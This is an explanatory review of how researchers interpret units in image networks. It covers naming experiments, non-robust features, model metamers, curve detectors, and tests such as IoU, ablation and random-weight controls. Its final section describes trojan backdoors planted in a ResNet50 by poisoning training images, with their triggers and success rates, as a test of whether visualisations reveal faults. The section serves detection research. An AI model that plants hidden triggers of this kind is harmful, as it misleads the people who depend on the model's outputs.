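*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an older naming experiment that tested synthetic images on their own. The researchers studied AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used a learned image generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units and showed each set to five or six people as a single panel. Participants said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it. If they saw only a common colour, shape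 or texture, they had to answer "no".

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Shared name matched the top photograph's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Output units were much easier to interpret than hidden ones, so results for output categories may not apply to hidden units. The low figures for hidden units may understate how often people saw something in the images, because a clear texture counted as a "no".

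The last column covers only the units that at least 80% of viewers said showed an object. For such units in the two hidden layers, participants gave the same kind of name 80% to 90% of the time, but that name usually didn't match the category of the photograph that activated the unit most. Everyone saw dogs in one panel, and the top photograph did show a retriever. But the unit's highest selectivity score, which compares a category's average activation with that of all other photographs, was for "monitor".

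A name can be correct even if it doesn't match one photograph, and the conv5 figure is based on only about 11 units. But the viewers may have agreed on a wrong name because the generator gave them all the same misleading object to recognise.

A name that fits the top photographs can still be a poor description of the unit. For one hidden unit, 59 of the 60 photographs with the highest activations showed monarch butterflies, so someone who saw only those would call it a monarch detector. But the other 1,182 monarch photographs in Gale and colleagues' set activated the unit less strongly, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all.

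## Features that match no human concept

The monarch label missed many of the photographs it should have covered, but the unit clearly does respond to monarchs. A label can be wrong in a more basic way if people have no concept for what activates the unit. Viewers may not notice, because they can still find a familiar concept that roughly fits.

### How an unfamiliar feature gets a familiar name

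A unit might respond to fine texture beside a smooth area. Photographers often focus on a bird's feathers and leave the background blurred, so the photographs that activate this unit most might all show birds. Because viewers have a word for birds but not for this contrast in texture, they might mistake the unit for a bird detector.

| Photograph | Is the unit active? | What "bird detector" predicts |
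|---|---|---|
| Sharp bird, blurred leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Clear sky | No | No |
| Bird among equally sharp leaves | No | Yes |
| Knitted jumper against a plain wall | Yes | No |

The label is right about the first two photographs and wrong about the other two. But people look at photographs like the first two, because they come from the extremes of the unit's range. Someone who checks the label against more of the top photographs will find more birds and become more confident in it. A forced choice between a sharp bird and a clear sky would also seem to confirm the label. A synthetic image might show fine texture next to a smooth patch, but a viewer who already expects birds could easily see this as feathers against the sky.

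In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a single unit whose activation matched the positive or negative tone of sentences reasonably well on a standard dataset. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the unit to differ from the human idea of sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has described yet, though they don't think the label is bad. They don't measure any such differences, so the label may be more accurate than they suspect.

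A feature may match no human concept because people cannot perceive it, because they can see it but have no word for it, or because they recognise everything it responds to but don't understand why those things belong together. Practice or a new word might help in the last two cases, but neither would help people see a pattern they cannot perceive.

### Patterns too faint to see

The best-known evidence for features that people can't perceive comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For a choice between two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

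E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. In other words, f tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. A useful feature is also robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to every image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is non-robust if an adversary can push its average below zero. If a feature has an average of 0.9 and the adversary can lower it by 0.2, the average is still 0.7, so the feature is robust. If another feature has an average of 0.5 and the adversary can lower it by 1.2, the average becomes −0.7 and the feature points to the wrong category. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, because both help to classify unaltered photographs.

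To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nothing else could help much:

1. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and chose a target category for each image.
2. They altered each image very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target category.
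3. They replaced the image's correct label with the target category.
4. They trained a new classifier on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the altered images look like the originals with the wrong labels. The researchers picked the target labels at random in one version and based them on the original category in the other, so that every dog might be labelled "frog". They repeated both versions on a restricted set of ImageNet categories. The figures are percentages of correct answers on ordinary photographs.

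| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. In the last row, the visible content of the training images points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned from what people see would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new classifier chose the correct category in 43.7% of cases, so the faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the target category.

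Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

### Whether the patterns are features or flaws

The main alternative explanation is that an alteration contains a weak trace of something visible. Altering a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, because photographs of aeroplanes usually contain a lot of sky. A new classifier could then learn to associate aeroplanes with blue, which is a concept people already have.

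Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could contribute by training a classifier on only ten simple features that small changes provably can't overturn. When trained on the random-target images, it correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper's table gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for the restricted ImageNet set, so the visible traces may explain a larger share than his comparison suggests. When trained on the fixed-target images, his classifier was right only 6.8% of the time. Visible traces therefore don't seem to explain the 43.7%, although Goh's ten features were very simple, so his test can't rule out more complicated ones.

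Another objection is that many alterations exploit flaws in one particular network and have nothing to do with photographs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) deliberately created such alterations by searching for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary alterations of the same size. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary alterations. The classifier scored 2.5% because it had learned to match the visible content to its wrong labels.

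Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges their account as a whole but grants that it explains well why an alteration made for one network often fools others.

Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each sort is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much an alteration changed the copies' combined output. A score of 1 means the copies' output differs as much between the original and altered images as between ordinary photographs from the two categories. A score near 0 means the alteration affects only the network under attack. When each colour value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of successful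 alterations scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% when the limit was 8 steps. Stronger alterations therefore mostly use patterns that all the copies have learned.

### What a readable picture may leave out

Ilyas and colleagues argue from their results that priors designed to make explanations readable hide features that are predictive for the network. If so, some of the noise that researchers suppress in feature visualisations is part of what the units respond to. For example, a unit might respond partly to fur and partly to a faint pattern that accompanies fur in photographs. A prior that removes the pattern would leave a picture of fur, and the viewer would call the unit a fur detector. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly would all show fur and seem to confirm the label, but the unit might respond weakly to fur that lacks the pattern.

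One defence of the priors is that such patterns don't occur in real photographs, so a network can't use them in practice. Explainable Intelligent Systems warns that nobody has proved this. In a result that Engstrom and colleagues discuss, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found that networks can learn to classify images from their finest detail alone, which is evidence against this defence.

Not all the noise in a visualisation is necessarily informative. Nakkiran's alterations show that a network can also respond strongly to patterns that no other network has learned. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that requiring a visualisation to withstand small random crops, rotations and colour changes might separate these patterns from informative ones. When they applied such changes to images with ordinary alterations, the network still chose the target category 95.1% of the time, but when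 the alterations were designed to fool only one network, it returned to the original category in 85.7% of cases.

The 2017 recipe for feature visualisation also applies random shifts and rotations at every step. These may remove many of the quirks specific to one network while keeping the faint patterns that networks share, whereas blurring would weaken both. This is an inference from small pictures and from a network trained with the same random changes, so it needs a direct test. A researcher could take the fine pattern that a prior removes from a visualisation, add it to unrelated photographs, and see whether it activates a matching unit in a separately trained network.

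Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They therefore expect no visualisation method to solve the problem, and think the network's training has to change. Adversarial training changes it by including altered images with their correct labels. This fits the earlier finding that people predicted the units of such a network better from synthetic images. But in Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. It also produces a different network, so a readable picture of that network doesn't explain the original one.

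### Images that only the network recognises

Two images can look completely different to people but produce almost the same activations in a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such images model metamers. The name comes from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that people can't tell apart. Model metamers are the opposite of adversarial examples, where a change that people barely notice alters the network's output.

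To make a metamer, the researchers record a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing. They then take an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations at that stage. The search works much like activation maximisation, except that it copies the activations of a whole stage instead of raising one unit's activation. Every later stage then receives the same input, so its activations match too, and the network gives the metamer the same category as the photograph.

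Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. People recognised most metamers from early stages, which look very similar to the original photograph. Their accuracy fell with depth and was near chance at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. Their wrong answers for the late stages showed no reliable pattern. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech-recognition networks, whose late metamers sound like noise.

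A metamer from a late stage activates every unit in that stage about as strongly as the original photograph does. If someone interprets one of those units as a dog-face detector, the metamer of a dog photograph is a counterexample, because it activates the unit but contains no face that anyone can see. The interpretation could still be correct for all ordinary photographs, since nobody comes across such images by accident, but it would be wrong about what is required to activate the unit.

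Feather and colleagues also tested whether a prior would make metamers as recognisable as photographs. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made one network's metamers easier to recognise, but still far harder than photographs. Adversarial training helped more, though metamers from the late layers of those networks were also harder to recognise than photographs. The researchers left priors out of their main experiments because priors can hide how far an image is from anything people recognise.

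Ilyas and colleagues had earlier produced a related effect by changing one photograph until an ordinary network's next-to-last layer responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. The changed photograph still looked mostly like the original. Crawford and colleagues trained a classifier on such images, each labelled as the second photograph, and it classified 81.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Here people did recognise something in the image, but it was not what the network was responding to.

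How strange the images look also depends on the search method. Feather and colleagues say their method may not sample all of a network's metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats as equivalent. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original photograph. Metamers therefore show that a network treats some images people can't recognise as equivalent to the original, but they are a poor guide to what its other equivalent images look like.

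### A visible pattern without a name

The texture contrast in the bird example resembles a real feature. Inception V1 has a family of units that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes these units, using "frequency" to mean how quickly brightness varies across the image.

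People can easily see the border between a woolly jumper and a plain wall, so perception isn't the obstacle. But if shown that border and the edge of a bird against blurred leaves, most people would name the jumper or the bird, and few would think of the two edges as the same thing.

Schubert and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to identify the feature. Visualisations showed detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and dataset examples showed that very different objects could produce this contrast. The researchers then measured how the units responded to artificial images with patterns of varying orientation and fineness. They also traced the units' inputs to earlier units that respond most strongly to either fine or smooth patterns. The feature plausibly helps to locate the edges of objects, since a camera often keeps an object in focus and blurs what is behind it, which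 makes a change in detail a good clue to where the object ends.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues present these units as a small success, a natural and useful visual feature that they had not anticipated. They also report finding similar units in several other image networks. The case is good evidence that people can learn to understand a feature they had no word for, but weaker evidence of how often they will succeed. The feature is in an early layer, where units respond to only a small area of the image and depend on few earlier steps. And if researchers had studied another family of units for months without making sense of it, they would probably not have written an article about it.

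The researchers named the feature using existing words, but at first they had no reason to combine "fine on one side" and "smooth on the other."

### Familiar things in unfamiliar groups

A feature in a later layer may respond to things that people recognise individually but would never group together. Colin and colleagues suspect that foundation models contain "superhuman" features, which could be of this sort. They observe that these models' features tend to combine an object with its surrounding scene. For example, a feature might respond to a kettle, a tap and a patch of tiled wall only in certain arrangements, and a viewer would probably label it "kettle" or "kitchen".

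The idea that some features match no human concept is still a hypothesis. Colin and colleagues measured how well people understood the features, and low scores could have other causes. A feature may be a mixture of unrelated things, like the cats and cars of unit 55, or the sparse autoencoder may have divided the activations badly. The feature may also be an ordinary one that is hard to point to because it is active over a large area.

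Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could remove the features that people understand worst and measure the loss in accuracy. If those features are superhuman, the loss should be greatest on images that the model classifies better than people do.
- They could compare features from foundation and supervised models that are active over equally large areas. If the difference in human scores disappears, the size of the active area is a sufficient explanation.
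- They could check whether the same grouping appears in separately trained models. A useful property of the world should turn up repeatedly, while an accident of one training run should not.
- They could measure the feature on kinds of object that were absent from the examples. A real grouping has a rule that extends to new cases, but a mixture of cats and cars gives no reason to expect any particular third thing.

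Colin and colleagues retrained the autoencoders but not the models themselves, so the third check remains to be done.

### Whether networks and people converge

One view is that strange features will become less of a problem as networks improve. All networks learn from the same world, and some ways of describing it are more useful than others, so good networks should arrive at similar features, which people should be able to recognise. The high-low frequency detectors fit this view because they appeared in several networks and made sense once someone had worked out their purpose.

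Research on metamers also provides some support. Feather and colleagues found that other networks failed to recognise most metamers made from the late stages of an ordinary network, and that how well people recognised a set of metamers correlated closely with how well other networks did. Much of what looks alien in one network may therefore be peculiar to that network. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, though, because metamers from early stages look like the original photograph, so almost any person or network will recognise them.

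A more direct test is to make one image match several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this by switching between networks every few steps of the search. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but with suitable settings, metamers of a group of convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable. The quirks of individual networks seem to cancel out, leaving something closer to what people see.

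Non-robust features are the main difficulty for this view. Ilyas and colleagues and Crawford and colleagues trained networks that responded similarly to patterns people can't see. Networks can therefore converge on features that match no human concept. The two sets of results are compatible, because a group of networks may share both visible and invisible features. An image optimised for all the networks would contain both kinds, but a viewer would notice only the visible ones.

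Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to grow. They accept that it may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human performance, but they argue that machines which surpass people will have concepts that people lack. They point to adversarial examples as a difference that is likely to persist. Better performance may not require different concepts, since a network could outperform people by measuring familiar properties more precisely or by combining more of them at once. But if the convergence view were right, larger and more accurate networks should be easier to understand, and the experiments on nine networks and on foundation models found no such improvement.

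### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think that people will need new words for machine concepts if these differ from human ones. Their argument about bias is the most relevant to visualisation. A researcher who calls a unit a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it measures sentiment. Adding a small M for "machine" to the word "sentiment" reminds the researcher that the unit only overlaps with the human concept. Researchers could likewise label a unit in Inception V1 "dog-M" instead of "dog".

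They also argue that a word needs the right level of detail. An exact account of every weight would be too specific to reuse, while a very broad term would convey almost nothing. A short word can also combine with others more easily than a paragraph of description can, as "house" does in "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome for regular use. They therefore disagree less with people who would use such descriptions than the title of their paper suggests. The name "high-low frequency detector" is both a new term and a description in existing words.

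A new word doesn't explain anything by itself, as the researchers acknowledge. A viewer who reads "Dog-M" learns that the unit may differ from a dog detector but not how, and someone still has to find the cases where the two differ. In their own demonstration, the researchers mostly taught a language model new words for human ideas about the length and variety of its answers, then used the words to control what it wrote. They also trained a word for responses that the model itself rates as good, which people can use to explore those ratings. The demonstration didn't test whether a new word helps someone interpret a unit in an image network.

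### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. They developed a way to extract concepts from the network that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They then showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

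Earlier researchers had found signs of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. Schut and colleagues looked specifically for concepts that were new but teachable, so their result shows that some unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but not what share of AlphaZero's concepts that is. The students were also exceptional players who, according to Hewitt and colleagues, had each won a world championship title of some kind. Hewitt and colleagues think this matters because people learn best what lies just beyond their present understanding, and a beginner would have been much further from AlphaZero's concepts.

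These concepts are new ways of grouping pieces and moves that any chess player already knows. The study is encouraging for features of that sort, and perhaps for visible features without a name, but it doesn't apply to patterns too faint to see. It also measured whether the grandmasters found good moves, which someone can learn to do from examples without being able to state the rule.

The grandmasters studied each concept through many positions, whereas participants in a typical visualisation experiment see a handful of images and answer almost at once. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice. To test this, researchers could show people several hundred photographs, ask them to guess how strongly each one activates a poorly understood feature, reveal the answer after each guess, and then test them on new photographs. If their predictions improved, the feature would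 be unfamiliar but learnable. If not, the feature might depend on something people can't see, or it might have no single meaning.

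## How a reading can be tested

A viewer's label for a unit has to be checked against the unit, whether the viewer learned, invented or guessed it. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and his co-authors, describes one of the most thorough checks on record, of ten neurons in layer mixed3b of Inception V1 that appear to detect curves. The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect anything people can describe. Most accepted that early layers detect edges, and curves seemed a modest step further. Curves are also easy to draw.

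"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and Cammarata and colleagues separate four claims:

- The curve itself excites the neuron, rather than something that often accompanies curves.
- The neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- The neuron has no meaningful second function.
- The ten neurons together cover every orientation.

### Photographs from the whole range

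Every visualisation of these neurons showed curves, even when the researchers used a diversity term to make the images differ. This makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, but gives little evidence about what activates the neurons more weakly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats Huszár's example of how misleading an optimal image can be. A neuron that responds to random static may respond most strongly to a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all the static images, but hardly any of them look like it.

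Cammarata and colleagues randomly sampled image patches at every level of activation for one neuron, number 379. They used the neuron's activation before the network sets negative values to zero.

| Value of neuron 379 | Typical patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly off-angle |
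| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The gradual change is strong evidence that the neuron doesn't do something unrelated below its peak. To check the pattern more carefully, Cammarata sorted over 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. The activations differed clearly between his categories (curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, opposing curve).

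The patches that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves, but it was much less clear whether curves reliably activated the neuron strongly. Strong activations are so rare that most ImageNet patches the labeller would have called curves seem to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors, which matter a great deal when true curves are rare, so they did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

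The researchers also weighted each activation level by its size and frequency to estimate how much of the neuron's total output came from each category. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, with some justification. Cammarata had started to see afterimages of curves, so he could no longer tell whether faint ones were real. When the researchers visualised which activations in the previous layer had excited the neuron, subtle curves appeared in many patches he had called unrelated. But this check uses another visualisation to overrule a person's judgement, and the previous layer has its own curve detectors. A second person who labelled the doubtful patches without seeing those visualisations would have provided more independent evidence.

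### Drawn curves

Simple drawings can help show whether a neuron responds to a shape or to the objects that contain it. Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 show clocks, so a viewer could reasonably call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of many radii and orientations, without clock hands or numerals, and some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that excited it most matched the visualisation in angle and curvature. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim that the neuron responds to such curves in general.

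The neuron might still respond to any shape with the right orientation, so the researchers replaced the arcs with angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the direction of part of its preferred curve, and responded more when both did. Its activation rose further as they rounded off the corner. Straight edges and angles therefore excite the neuron somewhat because they roughly approximate a curve.

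The drawings also showed, as the photographs had not, that some tiny changes in angle or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. "A curve at this angle" describes the neuron's general behaviour well, but someone who used it to predict the response to a particular drawing could be badly wrong.

### The weights and a replacement

The evidence so far comes from the neuron's responses to images. Olah and colleagues also examined the weights that connect it to earlier layers. Its main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve when the earlier detector has the same orientation as the neuron, and the weights along that curve are negative when it has the opposite orientation. Short pieces of curve in the right places therefore increase the neuron's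 activation, and pieces facing the opposite way reduce it.

Photographs can reveal a second function only if the sample happens to include the right ones. Researchers can also look for one in the weights, because a second function would need its own inputs. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one there, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They concluded that any other trigger must be rare or weak. They also checked where the neuron's output goes and found that later units for circles and spirals use it as expected.

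*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the last step, which was to build an artificial version of the circuit with weights set by hand. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the researcher who set the weights did so without looking at the original network. A vague explanation could not have produced a working detector, so the researchers had more than a plausible story. But the newsletter adds that the artificial version did not handle colours and textures as the original did. The explanation therefore accounts better for how the neurons detect shape than for how they tolerate changes in colour and texture.

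More recent work has changed what these neurons are evidence of. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors at orientations that the ten neurons cover poorly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, then found that the known curve neurons all read from one continuous "curve manifold", a low-dimensional region of activation space in which position corresponds to the kind of curve. In the simplest version, two directions would hold cos θ and sin θ for a curve at angle θ. A neuron that prefers angle φ could then compute

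cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

and different neurons would use different values of φ. Adding terms such as cos 2θ allows narrower responses, and Fel and colleagues did find additional terms of this kind. None of this makes "a curve at this angle" a worse prediction of neuron 379's activation. It does undermine the further claim that the network represents curves as ten separate features.

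### Why few units get this treatment

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons and spent months. Much of their work would be hard to repeat on other neurons. An arc is easy to draw, but a comparable test of a dog's-head detector needs a three-dimensional model of a dog. The curve neurons are only a few layers from the image, so the researchers could trace every input. Because the ten curve neurons are rotated copies of nearly the same circuit, understanding one explains most of the others. By the newsletter's estimate, symmetries of this kind reduced the work about fiftyfold. The high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert and colleagues examined closely, are also in an early layer.

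In defence of quicker methods, Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that months of work confirmed and enriched that reading. This is encouraging, but they had picked a feature that people already had a word for and expected to find. Their result doesn't show how often similar study would confirm a first reading of a unit in a late layer.

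### An invented example

A much easier test needs only a set of photographs, the unit's activations and someone to say which photographs fit the label. In an invented example, the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, so a viewer labels it "dog fur". The researcher then runs 50,000 photographs through the network and counts how many raise the unit's activation above half its maximum.

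| | Dog fur | No dog fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above half the maximum | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Below half the maximum | 2,100 | 46,900 | 49,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50,000 |

The label is right for only 400 of the 1,000 responses (40%), and the unit responds to only 400 of the 2,500 cases of dog fur (16%). Still, dog fur is eight times as common among the responses as in the whole set, so the viewer had some basis for the label.

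The top nine did not show this. Nine drawn at random from the 1,000 responses would all show dog fur only about once in 3,800 tries, but the top nine came from the extreme end of the range, where dogs are concentrated.

Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. "Active if and only if there is dog fur" is correct for 94.6% of the photographs, but "never active" is correct for 98%. A more useful measure is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Here it is 400/3,100, or 13%.

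Suppose the researcher looks through the other 600 responses and finds wool, dry grass and bears, mostly in sharp close-up. This suggests two changes to the label.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Of these, above half the maximum | Share of responses covered | Share of cases found | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog fur | 2,500 | 400 | 40% | 16% | 13% |
| Any hair-like texture | 6,000 | 900 | 90% | 15% | 15% |
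| Dog fur in close-up | 500 | 350 | 35% | 70% | 30% |
| Any hair-like texture in close-up | 1,100 | 850 | 85% | 77% | 68% |

Broadening the label improves the first figure and narrowing it improves the second, so a researcher who reported only one could make a poor label look good. The last label does well on both. The threshold of half the maximum is arbitrary, so the researcher should check that the ranking of the labels doesn't depend on it.

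### Predictions that could fail

The researcher in the example changed the label after seeing the data, so the 68% partly reflects hindsight. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends scoring a label on data other than those that suggested it. The researcher should write down the new label, the threshold and the lowest acceptable score before looking at a new set of photographs.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers throughout interpretability to state hypotheses that a specific result would refute. They illustrate this with a series of claims about neurons that respond to particular features. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is untestable, because nobody has said what would count against it. The 
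prediction that "we should find feature-selective neurons" could be tested, but we would learn little from confirming it. A better hypothesis is that removing such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis that the network relies on directions instead, in which case removing the direction for curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

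They do not object to pictures as a source of ideas, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualisations for exploration. But they warn that a vivid image can make people feel they understand something whether or not the image is accurate, and suggest that researchers be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard to newer methods that intervene on a network. It finds that these methods more often produce claims that could fail, but still fall short of what debugging needs: a stable unit, predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success. Sparse autoencoder features that change from one training run to the next would be hard to treat as stable units.

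### Removing the unit

Researchers can ablate, or remove, a unit by setting its activation to zero, then measure how the network's output changes. This tests the last step of the inference, in which people infer how the network uses a unit from what the unit responds to. If the hair-texture reading is right, ablation should mainly hurt categories that the network tells apart by that texture. A fair test would also ablate similarly active units in the same layer for comparison, since removing almost any unit may do some harm.

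A unit can have a correct label and still fail this test. The "sentiment neuron" tracks the tone of a text fairly well, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment, presumably because other units carried the same information. Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that image networks whose units respond selectively to particular categories did not generalise better, and that the selective units were no more important than confusing ones. In language models, however, Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

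Ablation also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, because the rest of the network was trained with the unit present. A drop in accuracy shows that the finished network depends on the unit, but not that it needed to learn such a unit. To test whether networks need category-selective units, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on them. The networks performed about as well without these units, and sometimes better.

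None of these results shows that a label such as "dog fur" misdescribes a unit's responses. If removing the unit makes the network worse at recognising dogs, the unit might be detecting fur, snouts or collars. A claim such as "the network uses this unit to recognise fur" therefore needs both the table of responses, to test what the unit detects, and the ablation, to test whether the network uses it.

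### Networks that have learned nothing

A visualisation method should give different results for a trained network and one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos report that many of the methods in this test produced nearly the same maps after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, and people found them convincing because people notice edges too.

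The same control would suit feature visualisations. A researcher could make images for units in a trained network and in a randomly initialised copy, mix them up, and ask people to name what they see. If people name objects as often and as confidently for the random network, then being able to name an object in an image is not evidence that the network learned it. This problem seems most likely with images made using a learned generator, which can supply an object whatever the unit responds to. The control tests the method but can't show whether a particular label is correct. A unit with random weights still responds to some images more than others, and a person could in principle describe that response correctly.

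A smaller test is to check that the images come from the right network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* compared a popular converted copy of Inception V1 with the original and found small differences in one type of layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour.

### Features planted on purpose

Researchers can't check a reading of an ordinary unit against a known correct answer, but they can if they plant the feature themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 to make 12 specific mistakes, known as trojans. Each has a trigger, such as a smiley face, that makes the network assign an image to a particular wrong category, such as "bullfrog".

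| Trigger | Examples | Change to the training images | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Repainted 1 in 3,000 in that style | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 that already contained the object | 31–43% |

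The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise images that might reveal the triggers, and showed people the ten best images from each method for each trojan. Participants had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The 1,000 participants were in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

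On average, people chose correctly no more than 50% of the time with any single method. If we allow for lucky guesses, a score of 50% would mean that people knew the answer in about 43% of cases. People had the best average score when they saw all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method revealed the style triggers.

Whether feature visualisation helped people find an answer that was certainly there depended on the choice of prior. The researchers found no compelling sign of success with images of the output unit for the wrong category when they made them with the Fourier coordinates of the 2017 recipe. But visualisations of the same output units were among the four best methods when the researchers used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

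Visualisations of hidden neurons were less effective. To choose them, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the next-to-last layer and kept the ten that most raised the score of the wrong category. But they did this on validation images, few of which would have contained a smiley face, so the chosen neurons may have been the ones that recognise real bullfrogs. The result suggests that browsing hidden neurons is an unreliable way to find an unknown fault, but it doesn't test whether people interpret those neurons' images correctly. Testing that would require planting a feature in a known hidden neuron.

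The triggers were also things that members of the public easily recognise, and participants chose from a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. The test does not cover features that match no human concept.

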